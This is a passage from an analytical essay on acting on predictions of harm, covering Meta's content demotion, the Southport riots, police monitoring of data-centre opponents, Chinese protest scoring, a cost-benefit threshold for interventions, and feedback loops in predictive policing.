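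Platformer reported that Meta's own analyses found its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. That figure doesn't measure how much the classifiers also reduced the reach of true posts, since a system that cut the reach of every post by 90% would produce the same result. The overall effect would also depend on how many hoaxes they missed. If they caught only hoaxes that accounted for half of all hoax views, a 90% cut to those would reduce the total by 45%.

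Meta said it made the wider changes because it was making too many mistakes. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote in a post quoted by Daring Fireball (2025) that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. The hoax system relied mostly on demotion, and Meta estimated the benefit of those demotions internally, but its public error estimate covers only removals. About demotions, Kaplan said only that Meta demoted too much content that its systems predicted might break the rules. Platformer says Meta made the changes to please the incoming Trump administration. Both motives may have played a part.

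Mistakes in the United States later fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). However, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta was also removing less content overall. Halving removals would halve mistakes even if the same share of removals were wrong. If, for example, the share of US removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 9%, mistakes would fall by 40% with the same number of removals. To reach 75%, Meta would also have had to remove about 58% fewer posts.

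The precision of the removals is more informative. Meta first reported it in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. By the middle of 2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also disclosed in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

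A precision of 91% is compatible with the 1.8% calculated for a platform that screens new groups for future violence because the targets are very different. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples the content it acted on and has reviewers judge whether each item really broke its rules. They can usually tell by looking at the item, without predicting what its readers will do. The sample also excludes violations that Meta missed, and the rules had become more permissive in January 2025.

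For missed violations, Meta publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of content, with some exceptions. In the second quarter of 2025, violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook, which Meta attributed to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. This is the company's most direct evidence of a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Later changes are harder to interpret. Meta attributed increases in the third quarter largely to a change in how it trained reviewers. It attributed a rise on Facebook from about 0.15% at the end of 2025 to about 0.20% in mid-2026 to world events.

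These prevalence figures don't cover hoaxes, so they can't show what happened after Meta stopped demoting hoaxes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, sent Meta a list of nearly 150 pages that were spreading celebrity hoaxes and misleading AI-generated material, and Meta removed one of them. The owner of another hoax page said the page had almost doubled its followers since joining a programme that pays for popular posts. These examples show that hoaxes were doing well, but not how much the end of demotion contributed, because the payments could also have helped.

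Comparing the United States with other countries might help, because in some of them Meta still demotes stories that fact-checkers rate false. But politics and the hoaxes that circulate differ between countries. Outside researchers also have less data, because in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that showed which posts were most popular.

### Southport

The strongest argument for acting quickly comes from what followed the killing of three girls at a dance class in Southport on 29 July 2024. Within hours, posts on X gave a false name for the attacker and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The suspect was a 17-year-old born in Cardiff. Police do not normally name suspects before charging them, and this one had further legal protection as a minor. Merseyside Police said on 30 July that the name was wrong, but could not give the right one.

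By three that afternoon, the false name had appeared more than 30,000 times on X, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism. The institute also found that X listed the name as a trending topic and TikTok suggested it to people who searched for news of the attack. So the most visible use of AI in this case was to recommend the false name. It is not publicly known whether any platform's software flagged it as a likely cause of violence.

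That evening, after a vigil for the girls, rioters attacked a mosque in Southport and injured more than 50 police officers. Anyone trying to prevent the attack had little more than 30 hours after the killings to act. By then the story was clearly spreading and clearly false, and only the chance of violence was uncertain. The police had already contradicted the posts that stated the false name as fact, so demoting them would have restricted very little legitimate speech, far less than suppressing the laptop story did.

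It is unclear whether demotion would have prevented the riot. On 1 August a judge allowed the media to publish the suspect's real name, partly to counter misinformation. Some of the worst violence came after that, including a 4 August attack on a hotel in Rotherham that housed asylum seekers. Many of those rioters must have had reasons that did not depend on the false name. Demotion might have made the first riot smaller and so prevented some of the later ones, or the killings might have been enough to start the later riots anyway.

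Police acted in advance on a later alarm, when posts on Telegram, a messaging service, named immigration lawyers and advice centres as targets for the evening of 7 August. They prepared for more than 100 gatherings and had about 6,000 specialist officers ready. Very few rioters came, and thousands of people turned out to oppose them. The police presence, the prison sentences that courts had begun to impose, or the size of the counter-protests may have deterred an attack. The posts may also have been a bluff.

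### A police bulletin on opponents of data centres

In June 2026, Sledge and Biddle revealed the monitoring of posts against AI data centres in Philadelphia. The monitoring concerned a threat with no date or place. Its source was a bulletin dated 4 December 2025 from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the city's police department that shares intelligence among local, state and federal agencies. The centre's analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres in the region and would probably escalate.

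According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), the analysts based this prediction on online news, a journal article and reports on public material from the US Department of Homeland Security. They had "medium confidence" in the potential for attacks, but acknowledged having no specific information about plans against any site near Philadelphia. Neither newspaper report describes any use of AI to find or assess the posts, so the published evidence suggests that people made the prediction.

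Some of the posts deserved a closer look because users had talked about burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives. Others had much less to do with violence. Sledge and Biddle found that the examples included a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

The analysts also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly, so this category can include lawful protest. Such an indicator can be statistically valid but nearly useless. Suppose one in 10,000 opponents of a data centre would attack it, every attacker protests first, and 5% of the other opponents also protest. A protester would then be about 20 times as likely as the average opponent to be an attacker, but there would still be about 500 peaceful protesters for every attacker.

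The prediction was also hard to disprove because it gave no deadline and specified no single site. A year without an attack would not have proved it wrong. Each EMBERS warning, by contrast, specified a date and a city.

Police sent the bulletin to other agencies across the country. It is unclear from the reports what those agencies did with it, so any harm to the people who had protested or posted is unknown. A police spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as a crime, but would not say whether the monitoring was continuing. Circulating an internal bulletin is milder than making an arrest, and it may help if a real plot appears. But it can also lead officers elsewhere to see a planning dispute as a terrorist threat, and the people described have no opportunity to correct it.

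Pennsylvania's governor had already apologised for a similar mistake in 2010, after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on campaign groups, including opponents of fracking. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying to let companies and federal law enforcement agencies exchange more information about US citizens.

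### Scoring petitioners in China

Chinese police have gone further in automating this kind of judgement. In *"An Invisible Cage"* (2022), Paul Mozur, Muyi Xiao and John Liu of the New York Times used procurement documents to describe software that police in Tianjin had bought to predict protests. The software, made by the surveillance equipment manufacturer Hikvision, collected data on petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. It scored how likely each was to travel to Beijing.

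The system scored individuals, but its purpose was to prevent collective action. The central government does not want groups of angry citizens gathering in the capital, and local officials do not want their failures exposed there. According to one document, the data would later be used to train machine-learning models, so the first scores may have come from simpler rules.

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined the code of an app that police used in Xinjiang, where the state has detained Muslims on a huge scale. The app directed officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using unusually large amounts of electricity. Some of its alarms appeared to follow simple if-then rules, such as checking anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else, so an operator does not need advanced AI to act on predictions about a whole population.

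The Tianjin case also shows that a correct prediction can do harm. Petitioning is legal in China, and the system was meant to predict journeys to Beijing to make a complaint. When officers stop someone who was making that journey, the alarm was correct, but the person loses the chance to be heard. A false alarm, such as stopping someone who was visiting a relative, may look the same in police records because neither traveller arrived.

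## When is acting on an alarm worth what it costs?

Whether an operator should act on an alarm depends on the no-action probability (*p*), the intervention effect (*e*), the size of the harm (*H*) and the cost of acting against a case that would have stayed harmless (*C*). *H* and *C* must be in the same unit, such as money or an arbitrary scale on which a riot counts as 100.

### The decision rule

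Suppose the operator acts against a group. With probability *p*, the group was heading for a riot, and the action prevents harm worth *e* × *H* on average. With probability 1 − *p*, the group was harmless, and the action costs *C* for nothing. Acting is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *e* × *H*)

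Suppose a riot does 100 units of harm and acting against a peaceful group does 2. If the action always prevents the riot, it is worthwhile when the chance of a riot is above 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. If it prevents only a tenth of the riot's harm, that threshold rises to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. The incinerator group has a 12% chance of rioting, so acting against it is worthwhile only if the action prevents at least 15% of the harm.

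The rule leaves out the cost of acting when the group really is dangerous. Most of the 30,000 members of such a group would be peaceful, and they would lose their meeting place too. If the action costs *C* in every case, the threshold becomes *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*), which gives 2% and 20% for the same figures. Leaving out this cost therefore matters little when *p* is small.

| *C* | *e* | *H* | Act when *p* exceeds |
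| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 100 | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 100 | 17% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 100 | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Any | Zero or negative | Any | Never |

Doubling *C* has the same effect as halving *e* or *H*, but in practice *e* matters most because it is the only one that can plausibly be zero or negative. If the action prevents nothing, it is not justified, however likely or harmful the predicted event is. An official who says the country cannot risk another riot has given a reason to care about *H*, but has not shown that the action would prevent one.

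*H* is easy to exaggerate. It has to be the average harm from the same target event whose probability is *p*. If *p* is the chance of any riot, including one that only breaks a few windows, an operator who sets *H* to the harm from the worst riot in living memory will act far too often. In the table, multiplying *H* by ten lowers the threshold for acting from 17% to 2%.

### Why average precision is the wrong test

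The rule applies to each case separately, so comparing the threshold with the precision of all alarms can give the wrong answer. Suppose an operator has alarms for 100 groups, of which 20 each have a 50% chance of rioting and 80 each have a 1% chance. Precision is about 11%. If the action always works, the threshold is 2%, so acting on all 100 alarms looks justified. But acting against each of the 80 weaker cases saves 1 on average and costs 1.98. Leaving those 80 alone would avoid a net loss of 78, most of the cost of a riot.

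It can also be a mistake to dismiss every alarm because overall precision is too low. The platform that screened 100,000 groups had a precision of 1.8%, slightly too low to justify acting on every alarm even with an action that always worked. But some of the 1,018 groups it flagged would have had a much higher chance of violence than the rest, and acting against them alone might have been worthwhile. To find them, the platform would need scores that it could read as probabilities.

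### Circuit breakers

The best-known proposal for acting early on viral narratives borrows an idea from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall suddenly. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, suggested that platforms do something similar with fast-spreading posts. *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation* (2020), a report by the Center for American Progress, sets out a detailed version. When a post about the coronavirus starts to spread quickly, the platform would temporarily stop recommending it in feeds and lists of trending topics, and would move it to the front of the queue for fact-checkers. People could still post it and send it to one another.

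A stock exchange can halt trading based on price alone, without deciding which trades were mistaken. But a platform that paused posts based only on how fast they spread would hold back a true flood warning along with a hoax. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore wanted platforms to look for other signs too, such as a resemblance to claims that fact-checkers had already refuted. This makes the pause more selective, but it brings back the errors of predicting which stories are false.

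Goodman's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* reports that Facebook was already piloting a circuit breaker in August 2020. The next month, false rumours spread in Oregon that left-wing activists had started the state's wildfires. MPR News' *Can circuit breakers stop viral rumors on Facebook, Twitter?* (2020) reports that calls about the rumours overwhelmed local emergency lines. Facebook labelled and demoted some of the posts but didn't start removing them for at least three days, by which time hundreds of thousands of people had seen them.

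In Britain, Ofcom proposed a related measure in June 2025 that would stop platforms from recommending material with signs of being illegal until somebody had reviewed it. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), which gives its final decisions, lists action on recommended feeds among the measures for children but not among those for all users.

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulation to estimate what a breaker would achieve. The researchers collected tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election and identified 454 bursts of rapid sharing, totaling about 10.5 million posts. They then fitted each burst with a model adapted from research on infectious disease. The model gives each story a hidden quantity called virality, which rises when accounts with many followers post about the story and decays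 as people lose interest. Virality in one five-minute interval determines the expected number of posts in the next.

A breaker that cut virality by 10%, starting four hours into each burst, reduced total posts by about 45%. Deleting every post on the subject after the same delay reduced the total by 56%, and deleting them after 30 minutes reduced it by 94%.

The model calculates virality from the logarithm of the posters' combined followers, so the 10% cut in virality has the same effect as reducing a combined following of a million to about 250,000. Nobody knows whether leaving a post out of recommendations would reduce virality that much.

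The 45% also assumes that the platform acts on every false story. If it caught one in 20, the breaker could reduce the total by about 5% at most. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report a 53% reduction from a modest combination of measures, but the breaker in that combination covers only 5% of the material. Nearly all the benefit must come from the other measures, which are prompts that make every user 10% less likely to share false stories and bans on accounts that repeatedly spread them.

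Without new restrictions, the model produced about as many posts as people actually sent, which is good evidence that it describes ordinary spreading well. It can't show how users would respond to a breaker, which they might get around by sharing screenshots. The data also contained only misleading stories, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many true ones a breaker would slow down.

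*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) simulated a stricter circuit breaker, which stopped each post at a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approved it. A limit of 100 caused a lasting drop in engagement with anti-vaccine posts, but limits of 500 and 1,000 did not. The paper concludes that reviewing every post that reaches 100 engagements would probably be too much work.

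### What real interventions have achieved

Interventions on real platforms have usually had smaller effects, largely because they came late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied the corrective notes that X users write and rate. They followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes, 6,757 of which had a note attached. They compared each of these with posts that had no note attached but had spread in almost the same way until the note appeared. A note reduced later reposts by 46%, but reduced total reposts over a post's life by only 12%, because about three-quarters of them had happened before the note appeared.

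Removal can also come too late to prevent much engagement. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined Facebook posts by 2,551 American news sources around the time of the Capitol riot. Posts typically received 90% of their engagement (reactions, comments and shares) within 30 hours. In the weeks before the riot, the median removed post had been up for 21 hours, and removals prevented about 21% of the engagement that the posts would otherwise have had. Six days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1%. Goldstein and colleagues could not distinguish Facebook's removals from publishers' own deletions. They could also have missed posts that disappeared within a day, so Facebook's fastest removals may have worked better than these figures suggest.

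Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, came closer to a fair test of Facebook's fact-checking programme. For 18 months they recorded which stories fact-checkers at the news agency AFP proposed at their daily meetings, then compared the stories AFP checked with similar ones it did not. Checking a story reduced its circulation on Facebook by about 8%, and the entire effect came from stories rated "False".

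Some of that reduction may have come from users deleting their own posts, since a published fact-check more than doubled deletions. The rest may be due to demotion, but Indicator reports that Meta has not disclosed exactly how its demotion works. Indicator also reports that AFP left some stories unchecked because it couldn't find definitive evidence. Stories that are hard to refute may spread differently from easily refuted ones, which would make the comparison less fair.

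If harm falls by the same fraction as circulation, we can calculate a threshold from each result. The table keeps *H* at 100 and *C* at 2, even though a note surely does less damage to an innocent author than a removal.

| Action | Reduction in spread | Act when *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breaker after four hours, simulated by Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 45% | 4% |
| Removal after a median of 21 hours, from Goldstein and colleagues | 21% | 9% |
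| Notes on X, from Slaughter and colleagues | 12% | 15% |
| Fact-checks on Facebook, from Cagé and colleagues | 8% | 20% |

These results all concern posts or stories. The most relevant evidence on groups comes from Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022), *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*. They identified 138 public groups that had repeatedly shared false links and found that engagement per post was typically 31% lower during periods when Facebook's rules called for demotion. Among groups that had publicly complained of being demoted, the typical fall was 16%. But the total daily engagement of all these groups showed no downward trend during 2021. Demotion may have slowed their growth, or the groups may have offset its effect. An administrator could also cancel a penalty by deleting the offending post.

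The larger difficulty is that these studies measure attention, whereas *e* is a fraction of harm. Suppose a rumour would inspire an average of three people, acting independently, to attack the incinerator. The chance of at least one attack is 95%. Reducing the audience by 12%, which looks useful in the table, lowers that chance only to 93%. A riot that needs a crowd might be much more sensitive to audience size, because keeping a few early participants at home can stop others from joining. None of these studies shows which kind of attack is more common.

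### When the action makes things worse

The intervention effect can also be negative. In Bangladesh in 2024, violent dispersal was the best predictor of larger protests the next day, and the founders of Stop the Steal used the removal of their Facebook group to recruit. A crackdown frightens some people into staying home and angers others into coming out, and the balance can differ between movements. If acting halves the expected harm in two cases out of three and doubles it in the third, the average effect is zero, even though acting usually works.

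Milder actions seem less likely to provoke people, but there is little evidence for this. Vincent and colleagues found 100 posts in which groups publicised their demotion, which might start a backlash. Engagement with those groups' posts still fell on average, so any sympathy they gained did not make up for the lost visibility.

The basic rule ignores the danger of provoking a harmless group. Suppose the platform acts against all 1,018 groups that its system flagged, and 2% of the 1,000 harmless ones become so angry that they riot. That causes 20 riots, more than the 18 that would have happened if the platform had left every flagged group alone. An operator should therefore add the extra chance of a riot, multiplied by *H*, to *C*, the cost of a false alarm. With a 2% chance and *H* at 100, *C* doubles from 2 to 4. The threshold for an action that prevents a tenth of the harm then rises from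 17% to 29%.

### What a false alarm costs

*C* includes the audience that a harmless group loses when it is demoted by mistake. Demotion presumably works in much the same way on such a group as it did in the studies of effectiveness, so a wrongly demoted campaign might lose roughly a sixth to a third of the responses to each of its posts. The loss matters most just before a decision such as the council's vote.

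Surveillance can also discourage people whom nobody has flagged, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney looked for this effect by comparing visits to Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney chose the articles using a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords and studied 32 months of traffic (Techdirt, *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*). Visits to the 48 articles, which included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", fell by nearly 30%, according to The Washington Times (2016).

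Another explanation, from an article republished by Strategic Study India (2016), is that people may have lost interest in terrorism because stories about government surveillance dominated the news for months. One of Penney's other results counts against this. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell even further for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially private, as one would expect if readers were afraid. This result is not conclusive, because the most sensitive topics may also have depended most on the news.

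Even if fear caused the whole decline, the study doesn't give a value for *C*. It measured reading, not joining a group or going to a march, which are more public and perhaps easier to deter. It also concerned a vast programme that became world news overnight, whereas a secret system for demoting posts may discourage nobody until a newspaper exposes it, and then many people at once.

Chilling is also hard to include in a rule for single cases, because the programme's existence causes it. Suppose acting on a month's alarms prevents 180 units of harm, and the false alarms do 100 units of harm to the flagged groups. The programme appears to prevent 80 more units than it causes. If knowledge of it also keeps enough other people away from lawful meetings to do another 100 units of harm, the programme does more harm than it prevents, even though every decision passed the test.

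### Who pays, and who notices

A riot that the system misses harms the people in its way, such as worshippers in a mosque, police officers and shopkeepers. A false alarm harms the group's members and others who would have joined it or heard its argument. The operator usually suffers little direct harm from either error, but it may get the blame.

Missed riots are hard to overlook because they make the news and lead to inquiries. But when an operator wrongly restricts a peaceful group, the group stays peaceful, so the restriction appears to have worked. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) lists demotion among the measures users are least likely to notice. An operator that judges itself by complaints will therefore hear about wrongful removals far more often than wrongful demotions, and may conclude that wrongful demotions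 are rare.

Suppose a false alarm does a total harm of 2, of which 0.2 is a police unit's staff time and 1.8 falls on the group. If the unit takes the full blame for a riot and acting prevents a tenth of the harm, the unit has reason to act once the chance of a riot reaches 2%, while the threshold for society as a whole is 17%. A platform could have the opposite incentive. If it bears only 5 of a riot's total harm of 100 but loses the full 2 when it angers innocent users, it will wait until the chance of a riot reaches 80%.

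Whether an operator notices an error also depends on whom it flagged. Republican politicians were still complaining years later about Facebook's demotion of the laptop story, but a campaign against a town's incinerator could lose a third of its audience without anyone at the company hearing of it. Public statistics may not help. Goldstein and colleagues point out that counts of removed posts don't distinguish between deleting a post after everyone has seen it and stopping it early.

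A platform with a poor classifier can make both kinds of error at once, so an increase in one is not always the result of reducing the other. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Ofcom is concerned that platforms are hiding harmless material from children, while evidence suggests that illegal hate speech and terrorist content remain online.

### Can anyone put a price on a right?

With *H* at 100, *C* at 2 and an action that halves the harm, an operator following the rule would act against every group like the incinerator campaign, although 88 of every 100 would have stayed peaceful. Many people would object that losing the right to speak or assemble can't be scored as 2 and weighed against a riot scored as 100. The peaceful groups have done nothing to forfeit that right, and other people get the benefits of suppressing them. The rule also has no natural limit, since anyone who can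 persuade others that *H* is enormous can justify acting against almost anybody. Authoritarian governments have already used laws against false information to punish their critics.

Defenders of the calculation reply that an operator with a threshold has set a price whether it admits this or not. Rearranging the rule shows what the price is:

*H* ÷ *C* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *e*)

An operator that acts once the chance of a riot reaches 10%, and expects to prevent half the harm, treats a riot as 18 times as bad as a false alarm. If it acts at 1%, it treats a riot as 198 times as bad. Once someone has calculated this ratio, the public can debate it. Refusing to act also has a downside, and the people whom rioters attack have rights too.

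This is a good answer to a police unit that breaks up marches when the score reaches 0.10 while insisting that rights can't be weighed against anything else. It is less convincing against someone who rejects a type of action altogether. A government that refuses to ban gatherings on the basis of a statistical score isn't making an arithmetic mistake, just as a court isn't making one when it refuses to jail offenders' relatives, however well family ties might predict crime.

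Treating rights as firm limits on every action is difficult, because almost anything the police do near a crowd might burden innocent people. People who hold this view still have to say how much evidence justifies sending officers to watch a march. It seems more reasonable to decide first which actions an alarm can ever justify, and then weigh expected harms and benefits only to choose among those. The permitted actions might include reading public posts or checking a claim. Arrests and bans would then require evidence of what particular people had done or planned, however high the group's score.

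### Mild actions, many times over

Milder actions have a lower *C*, but usually a lower *e* as well. Suppose removing a group costs 2 if the group is harmless and prevents half the harm if it is not, while demoting it costs 0.2 and prevents a tenth. Demotion is then worthwhile when the probability that the group is harmful is above about 2%, and removal becomes the better choice above about 4%. An operator that can only remove groups would have to either ignore many of the cases that demotion could address or treat them too harshly.

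An operator can lift a temporary restriction if the alarm proves false, but online posts are short-lived, so lifting it late does little for an innocent author. If a post would have received 90% of its engagement within 30 hours, lifting a restriction after 30 hours recovers little of that engagement. Late removals fail to stop harmful posts for the same reason. A pause of an hour or two is much easier to defend, provided that somebody reads the post during that time.

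Some of the mildest measures apply to everyone and need no alarm. In an experiment reported in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) showed French Facebook users false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European elections. Each additional click required to share a statement substantially reduced sharing. According to the Center for American Progress, WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages after it limited users to forwarding them to one chat at a time. That figure covers both true and false messages. Measures aimed at individual users also raise fewer problems for free expression than changes to what a platform shows, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

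The same rule applies to these universal measures, with the base rate in place of *p*. If 20 groups in 100,000 would turn violent and a measure prevents a tenth of the harm, its cost to each harmless group must be below 0.002, a thousandth of the 2 used above. An extra click might meet that standard, but a warning on every fast-growing post might not. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that labelling unchecked posts could cast needless doubt on many of them and leave users tired of trying to work out what is true.

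Small harms also add up when an operator acts on many alarms. If the platform demotes all 1,018 flagged groups, and each demotion of a harmless group does 0.2 units of harm, the 1,000 false alarms do 200 units of harm a month. Preventing a tenth of the harm from the 18 dangerous groups avoids only 180 units, so the demotions do slightly more harm than good overall, even though each one is mild.

The true total could be much higher, because the costs may compound. If a platform demotes one campaign against an incinerator, residents can still hear the argument from other groups. But people outside these campaigns may hardly hear it if the platform's model flags opposition to incinerators as a warning sign and the platform demotes most such campaigns at once.

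## How does acting on predictions distort later predictions?

A forecasting model needs fresh data to stay accurate, but once an operator acts on its forecasts, the fresh data partly reflect those actions. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing, where software tells officers which places to patrol and the crimes they find there go into the next forecast. PredPol, whose forecasts did badly in Plainfield, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime raises the predicted rate nearby for a while. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays the objection that seismographs are everywhere and record earthquakes wherever they happen, while many crimes are recorded only if an officer sees them.

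### Two districts and one record

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A and a black ball for one in district B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and patrol the matching district. If the officer sees a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. Only crimes seen on patrol enter the record, and the police patrol each district in proportion to its share of past recorded crime.

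Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, and a patrol in either finds a crime 10% of the time. By chance, the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Of the next 100 patrols, about 60 go to A and find six crimes, while 40 go to B and find four. The record is now 66 to 44, which is still a 60% to 40% split, and another 100 patrols will on average leave that split unchanged. The police keep collecting data, but the record gets no closer to showing that the districts have the same crime rate.

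Luck can shift the split of patrols, but by less and less as the record grows. Ensign and colleagues show that the split settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, with the two starting counts as its parameters. If the record starts with six crimes in A and four in B, A's final share of patrols averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If it starts with one crime in each, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

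Unequal crime rates produce a different result. Suppose patrols find a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, the record starts with 50 crimes in each, and the police send out 100 patrols a round. On average, the record develops like this:

| After round | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Share of next patrols sent to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 55 | 60 | 52% |
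| 2 | 60 | 70 | 54% |
| 3 | 64 | 81 | 56% |
| 14 | 106 | 217 | 67% |
| 240 | 450 | 4,050 | 90% |

B has twice as much crime as A, so a force that wants to patrol in proportion to crime should send B two-thirds of its patrols. The police reach that share in round 14 and then exceed it, because each patrol in B finds more crime and B's longer crime record brings it more patrols. In the long run, every patrol goes to B.

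In Ensign and colleagues' model, the police eventually send every patrol to the district with more crime, however small the difference. They show this for districts A and B with crime rates of 10% and 11%, but districts this similar would take extremely long to reach that point. A's record grows roughly as a power of B's, with an exponent equal to A's crime rate divided by B's. If each record started with 50 crimes, B's would have to contain more than a trillion before B got 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, chance differences in the starting records would matter more. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ a lot. It is also much faster when the software discards old data, as PredPol does, because records from the neglected district expire and few officers go there to replace them.

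### Correcting the record

The proposed correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find. If the police send 90% of patrols to A and 10% to B, they discard each crime found in A with 90% probability and each crime found in B with 10% probability. With equal crime rates of 10%, 1,000 patrols find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the police keep about nine from each. If B's rate is 20% instead, the 100 patrols there find 20 crimes and the police keep 18, twice as many as from A. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give extra weight to people they were unlikely to contact.

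The correction wastes data. In the last example, the police discard 83 of the 110 crimes they found. It also can't help with a district that no patrol visits, and it assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol on Oakland data, its allocations varied wildly from one run to the next. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right split.

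Residents also report crimes, including where no officer is present, which helps correct the record. If these reports are accurate and police give them the same weight as crimes found by patrols, B's share of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 20% settles at about 73%, compared with 100% without reports and a correct share of 67%. The loop remains because sending more patrols to a district still adds more of its crimes to the record. For the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, the same formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier one, which is much closer to the correct 56.7% than sending all of them there.

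Real crime reports are not so accurate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims seldom went to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate.

### Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

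Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's method in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime because health surveys estimate drug use without relying on police data. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

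Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This shows that a biased record leads to biased forecasts even without a feedback loop. To add the loop, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

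The 20% figure was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would follow if extra patrols found extra crime, not how much extra crime they actually find. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve actual predictions. PredPol's defenders objected that the company didn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human rights data organisation HRDAG, Lum replied that the argument applied to any model trained on uncorrected police records. Lum added that the loop can start from unbiased records, because even a representative record stops being representative once the crimes found by extra patrols are added.

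The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but recorded crime also doubled or nearly doubled. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

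This is good evidence that, day to day, the software did not skew arrests more than the analysts did. It can't show whether the analysts' choices were fair. It is also a poor test of the loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions. Extra crimes found on one day could enter the records used to make both maps the next day, so a loop that built up over the year would affect both sides of the comparison. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes would also hide part of the loop if officers' presence raised both numbers.

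The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Los Angeles software forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby. But police find drug crime largely by looking for it. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if such software is extended to arrests or to crimes where officers have discretion.

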